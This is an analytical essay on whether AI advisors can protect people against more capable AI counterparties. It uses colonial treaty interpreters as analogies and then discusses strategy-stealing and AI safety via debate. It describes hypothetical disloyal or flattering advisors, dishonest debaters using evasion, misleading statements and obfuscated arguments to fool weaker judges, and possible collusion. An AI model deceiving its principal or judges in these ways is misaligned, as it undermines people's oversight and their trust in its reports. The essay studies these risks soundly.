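# AI advisors representing humans against more capable AI counterparties

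## A person, an advisor and a stronger counterparty

An AI advisor is a software system that reads, explains or negotiates terms on someone else's behalf. The person or group it acts for is the principal, and the counterparty is the AI system, or the AI-equipped organisation, on the other side of the deal. People have long paid lawyers and brokers to do this work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, explains that they do so because they lack the skill themselves or because delegation is more efficient. A landlord who could read a lease but has no time can check an agent's work afterwards, but a tenant who cannot follow the lease can't. Most of the difficulty with AI advisors concerns people in the tenant's position.

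The comprehension gap is the difference between what the counterparty understands of a deal and what the principal understands. Consumers already face a wide one. *Demo* (2025), a paper on a browser extension that answers questions about terms of service, cites research in which 86% of users spent under a minute on the terms and 93% accepted them despite deliberately unreasonable clauses. It also cites an estimate that American internet users would need 201 hours a year to read every policy they come across. Much of that gap comes from a lack of time, and a machine that reads quickly can narrow it a lot, but the kind that remains after the principal has read every word is harder to close.

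Suppose a private operator offers a town a 20-year contract to run its water supply. The operator's AI drafted the 400-page contract. One clause gives the operator control of the pumps if an index that the operator computes rises above a threshold. A councillor can read that clause in half a minute, but she will not learn from it how often the index would have passed the threshold in the last 20 years, whether the operator may revise the formula, or how the town would get its pumps back. The operator's AI may well have tested the formula on decades of rainfall and demand data before proposing the threshold. The council, which has one part-time lawyer, hires its own AI advisor.

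### Reading, advising and negotiating

The council could ask its advisor to explain the contract, recommend whether to sign it, or negotiate for the town and commit it to a deal. Each of these jobs requires more trust than the one before.

Reading is the best understood of the advisor's tasks. *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Becher, described how language models can simplify a contract, adapt its presentation to the reader, interpret its terms and rank it against other contracts. It also warned that sophisticated parties could exploit the models. Their later paper, *How Smart are Smart Readers?* (2023), found that the models it tested cut contracts by 66.9% and saved almost 15 minutes of reading, mostly without losing the essential information. Some summaries were misleading or wrong, so the paper recommended the tools for everyday transactions in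 which nobody would hire a lawyer anyway. At the same rate of compression, the town's 400 pages would come down to about 132. The council could check the summary of any clause against the clause itself, but it would have to trust the advisor's choice of what to leave out.

The council can't check a recommendation just by reading the contract. To say whether the town should sign, the advisor has to know what the town cares about, weigh a lower tariff now against some chance of losing the pumps in year 14, and guess what other operators would offer. A mistake or a bias can enter at each step, and the council sees only the conclusion and the reasons the advisor gives. But the council can still take time to think, or ask somebody else, before acting.

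If the advisor can commit the town to a deal, that pause disappears. According to *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026), once agents act for their users, the decisions with the most effect are often ones the user never sees, such as which options the agent drops and how it settles a conflict between two of the user's wishes. The town's advisor might give up a cap on the index in return for a lower tariff, and the council would find out from the signed contract. An advisor that negotiates also knows the town's secrets, including the worst terms the town would accept, and the counterparty may be good at extracting them.

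Principals can grant this power by degrees. In October 2026 Walmart announced profiles for shoppers' AI agents, due the following month, that let a customer set a spending limit, require approval of each purchase or revoke the agent's access, according to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for the company's employees closed real sales with no human sign-off, though Anthropic added that it does not think people should deploy agents this way. None of Walmart's controls would help the town much. A spending limit works for shopping because a purchase has a price, but the pump clause costs nothing until the index crosses the threshold. Revoking the agent's access would prevent further deals, but the town would still be bound for 20 years by the deal already signed. If the council had to approve every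 step, the agent would go back to advising on whether to accept, and the council would have to judge that advice.

### Who is on the other side

AI counterparties have bargained with people since at least the end of 2021, when Walmart began using a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech article that draws on Bloomberg. Walmart gives the bot a budget and a list of needs, and the bot settles discounts and payment terms with human sellers. Walmart claimed deals with about 68% of the suppliers it approached and average savings of 3%. The trade has grown since. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes several firms that sell such agents, and repeats Pactum's statement that Walmart has used its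 bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers, who therefore wait longer to be paid. The figures are the companies' own, but the accounts show that a person in an ordinary commercial negotiation may already be facing a stronger AI counterparty alone.

AI systems on the weaker side arrived later. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) distinguish "assistant agents", which act for consumers, from "service agents", which act for businesses, and they observed that few products on the market could deal with each other. Most assistants clicked through websites built for people. Walmart's October announcement included a gateway through which ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Muse can search and buy directly. Agents see the same prices there as human customers do, according to Exame's *US$ 5 trilhões em jogo* (2026), so they buy without negotiating. Amazon, by contrast,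 sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 and this year won an injunction that keeps Perplexity's shopping agent off its site while the case continues. A counterparty with enough market power can refuse to deal with the principal's AI.

In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took the position that consumer protection rules apply to a company's AI agents just as they apply to its staff, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's note *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). A town council is not a consumer, so those rules would not ordinarily cover the water contract.

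Some counterparties could be stronger than these, such as a government whose AI is well ahead of its neighbour's. A more distant possibility is an AI system that bargains with people on its own account, for computing power, money or legal rights. No such party exists today. Pactum's bot bargains for Walmart, which keeps the savings. The nearest thing in the Project Deal experiment came when an employee told an agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. A system with real claims of its own would be much harder to face, because a deal with it might have terms that no human on either side understood. The water operator has managers who can explain its contract in court.

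### Shulman's proposal and his question

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, made a broad case for AI advisors on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argues that governing, reporting and voting are mental work, so cheap and very capable AI should change them a great deal. He expects it to help consumers with financial products they cannot now understand, and to help businesses and countries work out deals and agreements. In his extended example, Covid-19, an advisor that officials trusted would have warned them early what an outbreak could cost and shown them which office was holding up the tests. It would also have made unpopular decisions easier to defend, since anybody could look up the same advice. Shulman thinks AI advisors have an advantage over human experts because people can potentially look inside a machine and verify how it works.

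Shulman raises the main difficulty himself. When people turn to such a system, he asks, "how can they know they can trust that advice in high-stakes situations?" Someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets back a rule that suits OpenAI has reason to wonder whether the advice is biased. Shulman thinks the problem is fairly easy once AI is textbook science, because each party can then train its own advisor. It is harder before then, while one side leads. A country that lags in AI might have to negotiate with the leader over safety standards and a share of the proceeds, without the means to judge the leader's system. The leader may not want to hand over the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because they are the source of its bargaining power. Shulman suggests ways to check an advisor in such a position, and his best guess is that AI will leave people far better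 informed. But the town's position is much closer to the lagging country's than to that of a party that can train its own advisor.

Goldhaber makes a similar proposal in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* and lists several doubts about it. Advisors might flatter their users, and good advice might be too hard to validate. Many groups will claim to build truthful AI, and the public may be unable to tell which ones do, a worry he calls "truth-washing". Both writers also count on different people's advisors reaching the same conclusions, because rivals could then coordinate around them. This is awkward for the town, because if the operator's AI and the council's advisor agree that the contract is fair, they may be right or they may both have missed the same thing.

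### Four conditions

To close the comprehension gap, the council's advisor needs to be skilled enough for the task, be loyal to the council, and make different errors from the operator's AI. The council also needs some way to tell whether its advisor meets these conditions.

Loyalty here means acting only for the principal's interests, as the principal would judge them if informed. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly calls for agents that act exclusively for the people who use them. Because the standard is the principal's informed judgment, being agreeable is not enough. A mayor who wants the contract signed before an election may be delighted with an advisor that finds no problems, but that advisor would not be loyal to the town.

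Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold, as the pump clause shows. Suppose the town picks a small model that is loyal and unrelated to the operator's, and a university has measured and published its weaknesses. The model could still miss the pump clause, even though the council knows it misses a good deal. Test results make this plausible. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a small open model for Japanese law had to list the risks to a client in a clause proposed by the counterparty. It found about half of what Anthropic's Claude Opus found, and it did worst on clauses that were tilted against the client. The same model scored 0.829 at drafting whole contracts from a term sheet and 0.240 at review. The two scores measure different things, and the held-out drafting test covered only six contracts, but if the pattern is general, it favours whoever writes the contract.

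Stronger models do better. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites industry evaluations in which the best models match or outperform human reviewers on structured legal review, although contract analysis remains difficult when a document is long or the evidence is spread over several clauses. The town's contract is long, and the meaning of the pump clause depends on a formula that may be 200 pages away. Stronger models also do better at bargaining. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts 22.4% of the time in the main set-up, the middle tier 0.6% and the top tier never. Good models now seem to meet a minimum standard of competence, at least in simple deals, but an advisor that meets it may still be outmatched by the operator's AI.

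Suppose the town now has a first-rate advisor that runs on the same underlying model as the operator's AI. The operator's AI has made an honest mistake. It treated the index as a measure of neglected pumps, but the index rises in any dry year. The advisor is loyal and does well on every test the council can find, yet it makes the same mistake and approves the clause. The council knows that the two systems share a model, but knowing this doesn't give it an independent second opinion.

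A different advisor, equally able and built on another model, correctly identifies what the clause does but describes it to the council as standard. The advisor's maker earns a commission on every municipal contract that closes. An auditor discovers the commission the day before the vote, so the council can tell that its advisor is disloyal, but it has nobody else to ask.

Finally, suppose the advisor is skilled, independent and loyal. It warns the council that the index would have passed the threshold in 11 of the last 20 years. The operator's representative answers that the advisor has misread the formula, and shows a chart. No councillor can follow the argument, so they believe the representative, who seems more confident, and sign.

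An experiment on lie detection suggests that how much this last failure matters may depend on the quality of the advisor. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read game-show transcripts and tried to tell truth from lies with an AI's help. With a poor AI of undisclosed quality, they did worse than they would have done alone, but they recovered once they learned how good it was. A good AI helped them whether or not they knew it was good. This suggests that a principal can benefit from an advisor without being able to assess it, provided the advisor deserves the trust. But the council, unlike the people in the experiment, has an operator's representative telling it that its advisor is wrong. It faces the interpreter's problem, which is that someone who needs an interpreter to understand the other side usually cannot judge whether the interpreter is accurate or loyal.

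## The interpreter's problem in colonial treaties

To check an interpreter, a listener would have to compare what the other side said with what the interpreter passed on, and anyone who could do that would not need an interpreter. The listener cannot tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one, or either from a faithful translation of a document that leaves out half of what the parties agreed.

Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, used a good partial remedy for years before he signed a disastrous contract. He could not read. In the 1870s, when he granted a hunting licence or a mining right, he had one of the white residents translate his words and write them down in English or Dutch. Then he had a different resident translate the paper back to him. He put his mark on it only when the second translation matched what he had said. The method works as long as the second translator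 has no reason to help the first.

### The Rudd Concession

In September 1888, three agents of the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes reached Lobengula's capital, Bulawayo, to ask for exclusive mining rights over his whole country. Charles Rudd led the party. Francis Thompson spoke Setswana, which the king also knew, and Rochfort Maguire was a barrister. The king sent for Charles Helm of the London Missionary Society to interpret the draft document. He trusted Helm, who had run a mission nearby since 1875.

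Lobengula put his mark to the concession on 30 October. Rudd's party would pay him £100 every lunar month and deliver 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges and either a steamboat on the Zambezi or £500, as he preferred. In return, according to the text on South African History Online, they received "complete and exclusive charge over all metals and minerals" in his kingdoms, and power to do whatever they thought necessary to extract them. Helm added a certificate that he had fully interpreted and explained the document to the king and his council of indunas, the leading men of the kingdom. He and Rudd's wagon driver signed as the only witnesses.

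Helm later reported that Rudd had promised orally that the company would bring no more than ten white men to work in the country, would not dig near towns, and would live under the king's laws. These promises were not in the document, so they were unenforceable, but the king seems to have regarded them as part of the bargain. Helm's certificate could therefore have been true, since he could have translated every word correctly and still left the king with a false idea of the deal. Helm had heard the promises and knew the text, but he certified it without them.

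South African newspapers carrying news of the concession reached Bulawayo in mid-January 1889. William Tainton, a white resident who opposed the grant, translated a cutting for the king and embellished it. He told Lobengula that he had sold his country, that the grantees could dig anywhere, even in the villages, and that they could bring in an army to depose him. The king had Helm translate the concession again, and Helm correctly pointed out that its wording contained none of these things. But in March, Thompson himself told an inquiry that the document allowed the grantees to dig anywhere in the country. On that point, the king had got a better idea of what he had signed from Tainton's embellished translation than from Helm's literal one.

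Lobengula decided to publish a notice, which Helm refused to write down for him, so Tainton did. In the notice, dated 18 January 1889, Lobengula said there had been "a great misunderstanding" and suspended all action under the concession until he had investigated. On 2 April, according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, the MP Henry Labouchere asked the government whether it was true that Lobengula denied having knowingly signed such a concession and said that the missionary had interpreted it wrongly. Baron de Worms answered for the Colonial Office that the government had no official information. He said he could not tell whether the notice was authentic, but that if it was, competitors of Rudd seemed to have obtained it.

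Like his contract, the king's protest to London depended on an interpreter, whom London could not judge either. In June a letter from Lobengula arrived repudiating the concession, and Maguire objected that no unbiased missionary had witnessed the letter. Rhodes's company received its royal charter in October, and its settlers occupied part of the country the next year.

Historians disagree about how far Helm was Rhodes's man. He favoured Rhodes's bid because he thought it might make the Ndebele more sympathetic to Christianity, according to Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Were Lobengula and the amaNdebele tricked by the Rudd concession?* He did not work only for Rhodes, though. In July 1888 he had interpreted an earlier concession to the trader Thomas Leask, which promised the king half the proceeds. He therefore knew, when he explained Rudd's offer of £100 a month, that Lobengula had recently obtained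 a half share on paper. (Leask thought the half share made his own grant worthless.)

John Lockhart and Christopher Woodhouse wrote in a 1963 biography of Rhodes that Helm had become one of Rhodes's men. Stanlake Samkange called him a paid hack in 1968 but cited that biography in support, so his book adds little independent evidence. John Galbraith concluded in 1974 that Rhodes had tried to buy Helm and that nothing shows he succeeded. Even without a bribe, Helm wanted the deal for his own reasons, and Lobengula could not see how those reasons affected Helm's interpreting.

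### Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale

Menelik II of Ethiopia had his own interpreter but still signed a treaty whose Amharic and Italian texts differed in meaning. He and the Italian envoy, Count Pietro Antonelli, concluded it at Wuchale on 2 May 1889. Both texts had equal authority.

In the translations given in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (Rubenson, 1964), the Italian text of Article 17 states that the emperor, Menelik, "consents to avail himself" of the Italian government in all his dealings with other powers. The Amharic text states that it "shall be possible for him" to communicate with Italy's help. The Amharic text made that help optional, while the Italian text, if it bound Menelik, gave Italy control of his foreign policy. In October 1889 the Italian prime minister, Francesco Crispi, announced the article to the other powers under the General Act of Berlin,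 an 1885 agreement that required a state taking on a protectorate on the African coast to notify the others.

Nobody seems to have translated the finished text from one language into the other, so "mistranslation" is not quite the right word for this. Antonelli had brought an Italian draft. By his account, he wrote Menelik's corrections into the Italian as they went along, while the emperor's interpreter, Yosef, wrote them into the Amharic. There were so many corrections that both texts had to be copied out again. Yosef later said that Antonelli had dictated the treaty in French, in which case Yosef may never have worked from the Italian. Antonelli, however, knew some Amharic.

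A careful reader at Menelik's court would have found nothing alarming in the Amharic clause. A treaty of 1883 had used almost the same Amharic phrase. Italian drafts from those years had also let the king decide whether to send his letters through Italian officials, but the Italian wording had since changed.

In December 1889 Menelik wrote directly to Queen Victoria, the German emperor Wilhelm II and the French president, which suggests he thought he was free to do so. Early in 1890 he asked the right question, whether going through Italy was a matter of friendship or obligation, but he asked Antonelli, who represented Italy, the counterparty. Antonelli later recalled replying that it was a matter of friendship, and that if friendship failed Menelik could do as he pleased.

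Menelik learned from other governments that the Italian and Amharic texts differed. Wilhelm's reply, dated 9 March 1890, mentioned the new treaty with Italy and assured Menelik that the Italian government would consider his wishes sympathetically. Rubenson credits this letter and the British reply with exposing the discrepancy, though he allows that Menelik may also have had hints from France. By August 1890, more than a year after the signing, Menelik was protesting to the king of Italy. Count Augusto Salimbeni, Italy's representative at his court, tried to blame Yosef, but Yosef defended himself in such detail that Salimbeni gave up. Salimbeni wrote home that the trick was to put what Italy wanted in the Italian text and what Menelik wanted in the Amharic.

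It is still open to argument whether this was a trick. Rubenson holds Antonelli responsible because Antonelli worded the Italian draft himself and knew enough Amharic to see the difference. Giglio gives a milder account in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* (1965), in which Menelik refused to accept an obligation, Antonelli agreed that the article should give him only an option, and the Amharic recorded their agreement. Giglio argues that Antonelli left the old verb in the Italian because he cared more about what the two men had said than about what they had written. In this account, Crispi then decided to make use of the verb, against Antonelli's opinion. Rubenson replied in *Professor Giglio, Antonelli and Article XVII of the Treaty of Wichalē* (1966) that Antonelli created the discrepancy whether or not he meant to, since he could hardly have been ignorant of what his own text implied.

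On both accounts, Yosef's Amharic said what Menelik had accepted. The emperor's side had nobody to read the two finished texts side by side. If Giglio is right, the case is in one way more worrying, because the mismatch was careless and nobody had to be dishonest on the day of the signing. A more ambitious man made use of it five months later.

Both rulers also relied on what a negotiator told them, while the other side left with a written agreement. The town with the water contract could easily make the same mistake. If the operator's representative assures the council that the company would never really take over the pumps, a good advisor should ask which clause says so.

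### Autonomous and heteronomous interpreters

Menelik's interpreter belonged to his own side, but Lobengula's did not. *The empire talks back* (Cronin, 2002), an essay on power in the study of interpreting, distinguishes autonomous interpreting, in which a power trains its own people in the other side's language, from heteronomous interpreting, in which it relies on people recruited from the other side. Cronin's material includes the French traders who learned North American languages in the 17th century, as *Invisibility of the African Interpreter* notes, and learning the language oneself is about as autonomous as interpreting can be.

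Cronin's distinction between autonomous and heteronomous interpreters is about loyalty. In her account of it in *L'interprète en Afrique coloniale*, Tryuk (2013) explains that a colonial power that hired local interpreters saw every one of them as a possible traitor. Cronin was writing about the colonisers, but the peoples they dealt with had the same choice to make, usually with fewer candidates. From the king's point of view in Bulawayo, Helm was a heteronomous interpreter. Yosef was an autonomous one, and Thompson gave Rudd's party an autonomous channel to the king because he spoke Setswana.

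Tryuk doubts that real interpreters fitted either type. One of her examples is Boubou Penda, who interpreted for the French administrator Ernest Noirot in Guinea around 1900. Boubou earned 30 francs a month but acquired two sacks of gold, slaves, and herds of goats and sheep. An inspector reported that Noirot would not put up with anybody who was out of favour with Boubou. When the authorities put Boubou on trial, Noirot testified to Boubou's devotion to the French cause, and Noirot lost his own post over the affair. Boubou died in prison in 1905. His case shows that the stronger party can have the interpreter's problem too. Noirot held all the formal power between them and had known Boubou closely for 19 years, but he still could not, or would not, judge him.

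For somebody who needs an AI advisor, the nearest equivalent is the choice between training one and buying one. The town will have to buy, and the best product may come from a company that also sells to the operator. Even a loyal advisor may not be enough, since Menelik had his own interpreter at Wuchale, and Yosef's loyalty does not seem to have been the problem there.

### Four faults

The two treaties went wrong in four ways that are worth keeping apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

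An interpreter may be chosen by the other side, depend on it, or share its aims. Helm wanted the concession to succeed, and so did John Moffat, a missionary's son who was by then a British official. Lobengula knew Moffat well and consulted him during the talks, and Moffat told him that one large company would be easier to manage than many small ones. In 1889 Rhodes told Edward Maund, a rival syndicate's agent until the two groups merged, to go back to Bulawayo, pose as an impartial advisor and win the king over. Lobengula had plenty of advice in these years, but much of it came from people who wanted Rhodes to win or wanted a concession themselves.

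An honest interpreter may also lack the concepts that the deal depends on. At the inquiry of March 1889, William Mzisi, a Fengu man from the Cape who had been to the diamond fields at Kimberley, explained that mining would take thousands of men and that nobody could dig for gold without taking the land it lay in. No translation of the document could have conveyed this to the king, who had never seen an industrial mine and had imagined a handful of miners. At Wuchale the missing concept was legal. Even with a perfect translation of the Italian article, Menelik might not have guessed that Italy would use it to claim a protectorate by notifying governments in thirteen capitals. The town's advisor would have the same fault if it explained the pump clause accurately but did not know how a dry year affects the index.

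A loyal interpreter who understands the subject can still be outwitted. If Rubenson is right about Antonelli, this happened to Yosef, who produced a sound Amharic text while Antonelli kept a different Italian one. Helm may have been outwitted too, if he believed Rudd's promises about the ten men. The historical evidence is weakest here because it depends on what people intended. In Giglio's account of Wuchale, for example, no one was outwitted at the signing.

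The last fault is relying on one interpreter with no one to check him. In October 1888 Helm read the concession to Lobengula, explained it and certified his own explanation. The king's old practice of having a second person translate a document back would at least have produced another reading. That remedy has limits, because a second opinion could show the Ndebele that something was wrong but not whom to believe. At the inquiry, the indunas asked two more missionaries, Elliot and Rees, whether exclusive mining rights in other countries sold for sums like the ones Rudd was paying, as Helm maintained. They said no. The indunas concluded that either Helm or the other two must be lying. Elliot and Rees tried to persuade the king that honest men could disagree, without much success.

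Menelik found a better arrangement a few years later, when he signed a treaty with Britain in English and Amharic in May 1897. In a letter to the British envoy, printed in the Treaty Series' *Treaty between Great Britain and Ethiopia*, he explained that he had no interpreter who knew English well enough to compare the two versions. He therefore enclosed a French translation and proposed that it be "the witness between us" if the texts differed. The envoy agreed. Menelik's court had already used French in its letters to Italy, so the deciding text was in a language that people around him could read. The arrangement gave both sides a fixed text to consult in a dispute, and Menelik did not have to work out whether an interpreter was honest.

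### How far the comparison goes

A principal can test an AI advisor in ways Lobengula could not test Helm. Before anyone signs, a council, or a laboratory working for many councils, can have a copy of the advisor interpret the same document a hundred times for a hundred different listeners, or give it contracts with known traps to see which it reports. Researchers can also look inside the advisor, as Shulman pointed out, although the tools for this are limited.

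An AI advisor can also keep a full record of its exchanges with the operator's AI, and that record could be on the council's own server the same evening. Nobody can replay what Helm told the king in Sindebele. Rubenson searched the Italian archives for the original drafts of the Wuchale treaty and did not find them, and Giglio reported a year later that they were in a different file.

Other differences count against the AI advisor. Yosef and Antonelli were separate people with separate educations, but a council's advisor may be the same model as the operator's AI. A flawed advisor that 3,000 towns use could also mislead them all about the same clause, while Helm could mislead one king.

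Human interpreters and advisers also risked punishment. When rumours spread that Lobengula had sold his country, he had Lotshe, an induna who had supported the grant, put to death along with his family and followers, more than 300 people in all. The punishment was horrifying and probably fell on the wrong man. Still, Lotshe and Boubou Penda both had reason to fear being caught misleading the person they served. An AI system does not face prison, though the company that makes it might face a lawsuit.

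Military strength explains the different outcomes for Lobengula and Menelik much better than the quality of the interpreting does. Lobengula suspected within three months that the concession was not what he had thought, and he said so publicly. This did him little good, because Rhodes had the support of the British government and, in 1893, an armed force that conquered the country. Menelik took over a year to discover the problem with Article 17. He refused to accept the Italian reading, and when Italy invaded, he defeated its army at Adwa in 1896. Unlike either ruler, a town that discovers a bad clause can go to court, but only if it discovers the clause in time and the contract leaves it grounds for a challenge.

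Two treaties that ended in war or conquest are also a poor sample. Historians study them because they went badly, and agreements that interpreters handled well left less to argue about. The two treaties can suggest what might go wrong with an advisor, but they are not evidence about how AI systems behave. They are least informative about differences in ability. If Antonelli did outwit Yosef, he did it with one verb, and the two men were probably close in intelligence. The gap between an operator's AI and the council's advisor might be much larger.

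## Whether a less capable advisor can check a more capable party

The capability gap is the difference in skill between an advisor and its counterparty at the task at hand. Two arguments suggest that the council could be safe even if the operator's AI is very strong. The parity argument is that an advisor about as able as the counterparty can copy whatever the counterparty does, so a town that keeps the gap small is at little risk. The other argument is that checking work is easier than producing it, which would help even a clearly weaker advisor.

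### Copying the stronger party

The parity argument comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He wanted to know who would have influence over the long-run future if some AI systems were unaligned, meaning that they pursued goals people do not share. His assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much.

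The argument needs three premises. The humans must have AI systems that work for them and are about as capable as the unaligned one. They must start with comparable resources. And money, computing power, knowledge and other sources of influence must give influence to whoever holds them, however the holder later wants to use it. If all this is true, a plan that works for the unaligned AI should also work for people with different aims. An AI that starts with 1% of the world's resources should then end up with about 1% of the influence.

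Christiano allows for exceptions. One is that people who care less about the distant future than the AI does will end up with a smaller share of it, although he regards this as a one-time loss. In the discussion below the essay, he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, even after researchers had learned how to build aligned ones. A town would make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it hired an unaligned advisor when an aligned one was available.

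Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that people make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy and so failing to copy it. An AI that respects its user's mistakes will lose ground to one that has no such user. Christiano answered that he had in mind broad instructions, such as gaining influence that the user can use as they like, and an AI that serves what the user would want on reflection. The user then doesn't have to understand the strategy, but does have to trust the AI that carries it out, which is the same problem the user has with an interpreter.

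When the advisor is clearly weaker, the first premise is false, and the argument doesn't show how much the advisor can still secure. For example, it doesn't imply that an advisor 80% as good will secure 80% of the benefit. To copy a move, the advisor has to notice it, understand why it works and be able to carry it out. If the operator's AI has a tested reason for the threshold in the pump clause, a weaker advisor may see the number without understanding why it was chosen. The second premise also looks doubtful, since a council with one part-time lawyer is smaller than a water company. Even if both sides rented the same model, the operator could afford to run it for far longer.

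### When checking is easier

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a fair amount of trial and error by hand, but checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds. Computer scientists call the problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and the problems whose answers it can check quickly, given the right evidence, NP. Most believe that NP is larger, though nobody has proved it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the same distinction to supervising AI. For example, a person who could not program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise a good one.

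A weaker advisor can rely on this in parts of the water contract. If the operator states that its tariff table yields a certain sum over 20 years, the advisor can add up the table. If the operator supplies a proof that two payment formulas always give the same result, the advisor can check it line by line, even if it could never have found the proof itself. In both cases, the advisor has all the evidence needed to settle the question, and the evidence is short enough to go through.

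The pump clause may fail the last of these conditions. Suppose the operator plans to close an upstream reservoir in year six, which will push up the index every summer after that. The town would then lose its pumps even if the contract described the formula accurately and the historical record showed the index passing the threshold only twice in 20 years. Reading the contract and the record carefully would not reveal the plan, and a much stronger advisor would hardly do better, because it would lack the same information. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, whose outcome nobody can usefully debate if no one ever reveals it.

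Even when all the evidence is in the document, an advisor can confirm a trap more easily than it can rule one out. If somebody points to a clause that lets the operator raise the tariff without notice, the advisor can confirm it quickly. But the council mostly wants to know that the contract contains no such clause, and no single page can show that. If the advisor reports no traps, the contract may still contain one that it missed.

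### How debate works

Debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a less capable judge, is meant to address this difficulty by giving a capable system a reason to find the trap. In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information; that debater wins and the other loses.

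Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would not have thought of the passport, but can weigh it once a debater brings it up. Each debater picks the point most damaging to the other instead of listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali, so the exchange follows one line through a very large tree of possible arguments.

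The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend whichever part of the story the honest debater attacks, and a single flaw is enough to refute it. For example, suppose Alice says that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime.

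The complexity result generalises this example. A judge working alone can settle the problems in P. If one strong system offers evidence for its answer, the judge can settle the problems in NP. Every further round of challenge and reply extends the range, and if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

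The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, that the judge never errs on the last small step, and that the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with real people and real AI systems. They also worry that a judge who already believes a false answer may not give it up.

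Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, and the judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs that could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these games, the program arguing for the false digit had to name it at the start and stick to it. When that program could change its answer during the game, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The council could easily get a similar commitment from the operator by having it explain every important clause in writing before the council's advisor asks any questions.

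The town's advisor is better suited to judging a debate than to taking part in one. If it argued against the operator's AI in front of the council, the debaters would be unequal, and the theory does not cover unequal debaters. With the advisor as judge, the town could hire a strong model from another company as a critic and pay for each fault that the advisor confirms. The council would not have to trust the critic much, as long as it did not collude with the operator's AI. This still differs from the original proposal, which is a training method. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to learn honesty over many games, after which they can answer without a debate. The operator's AI will not have had that training on the town's behalf.

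### Arguments too long to search

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge, on questions that included physics problems. Dishonest debaters were evasive, used ambiguous words, or made true statements that together gave a false impression. The researchers found rules that dealt with most of these tactics. One rule let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy did not know what had been said since, so a dishonest debater had to settle the details in advance or contradict itself.

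They found no rule that stops obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can find. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have factors although no one has found them. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no factor below some value X and none above X, so it has none. The honest debater knows from a standard test that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can then likewise claim that the honest debater's proof must have a mistake somewhere.

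Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, because factoring is famously hard and the test is not. Their physics debates worried them more. A dishonest debater could support a wrong answer with a plausible statement that had about an even chance of being true, support that statement with another, and continue until there were enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. The result looked much like an honest argument, which was also long, with about 30 steps before the debaters had expanded even half of the tree. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the right side.

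Spot checks are not much use here. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, a judge who examines 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if someone could find a flaw by searching at random, either because the argument is fairly small or because it would survive a few errors. In complexity terms, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to MA, roughly the class of problems for which one party can write out a whole proof and the judge can check it quickly using some random sampling.

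This could affect the town even if the operator were honest. The operator's AI could justify the tariff with a financial model of several thousand linked assumptions, each reasonable on its own. The town's critic might suspect that the total is too high without being able to say where the model goes wrong.

### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) answer the objection in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing the critic's job. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. In the last round, human judgment settles what remains. The prover earns a reward in proportion to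 the estimator's error, but only if it named the direction of the error correctly.

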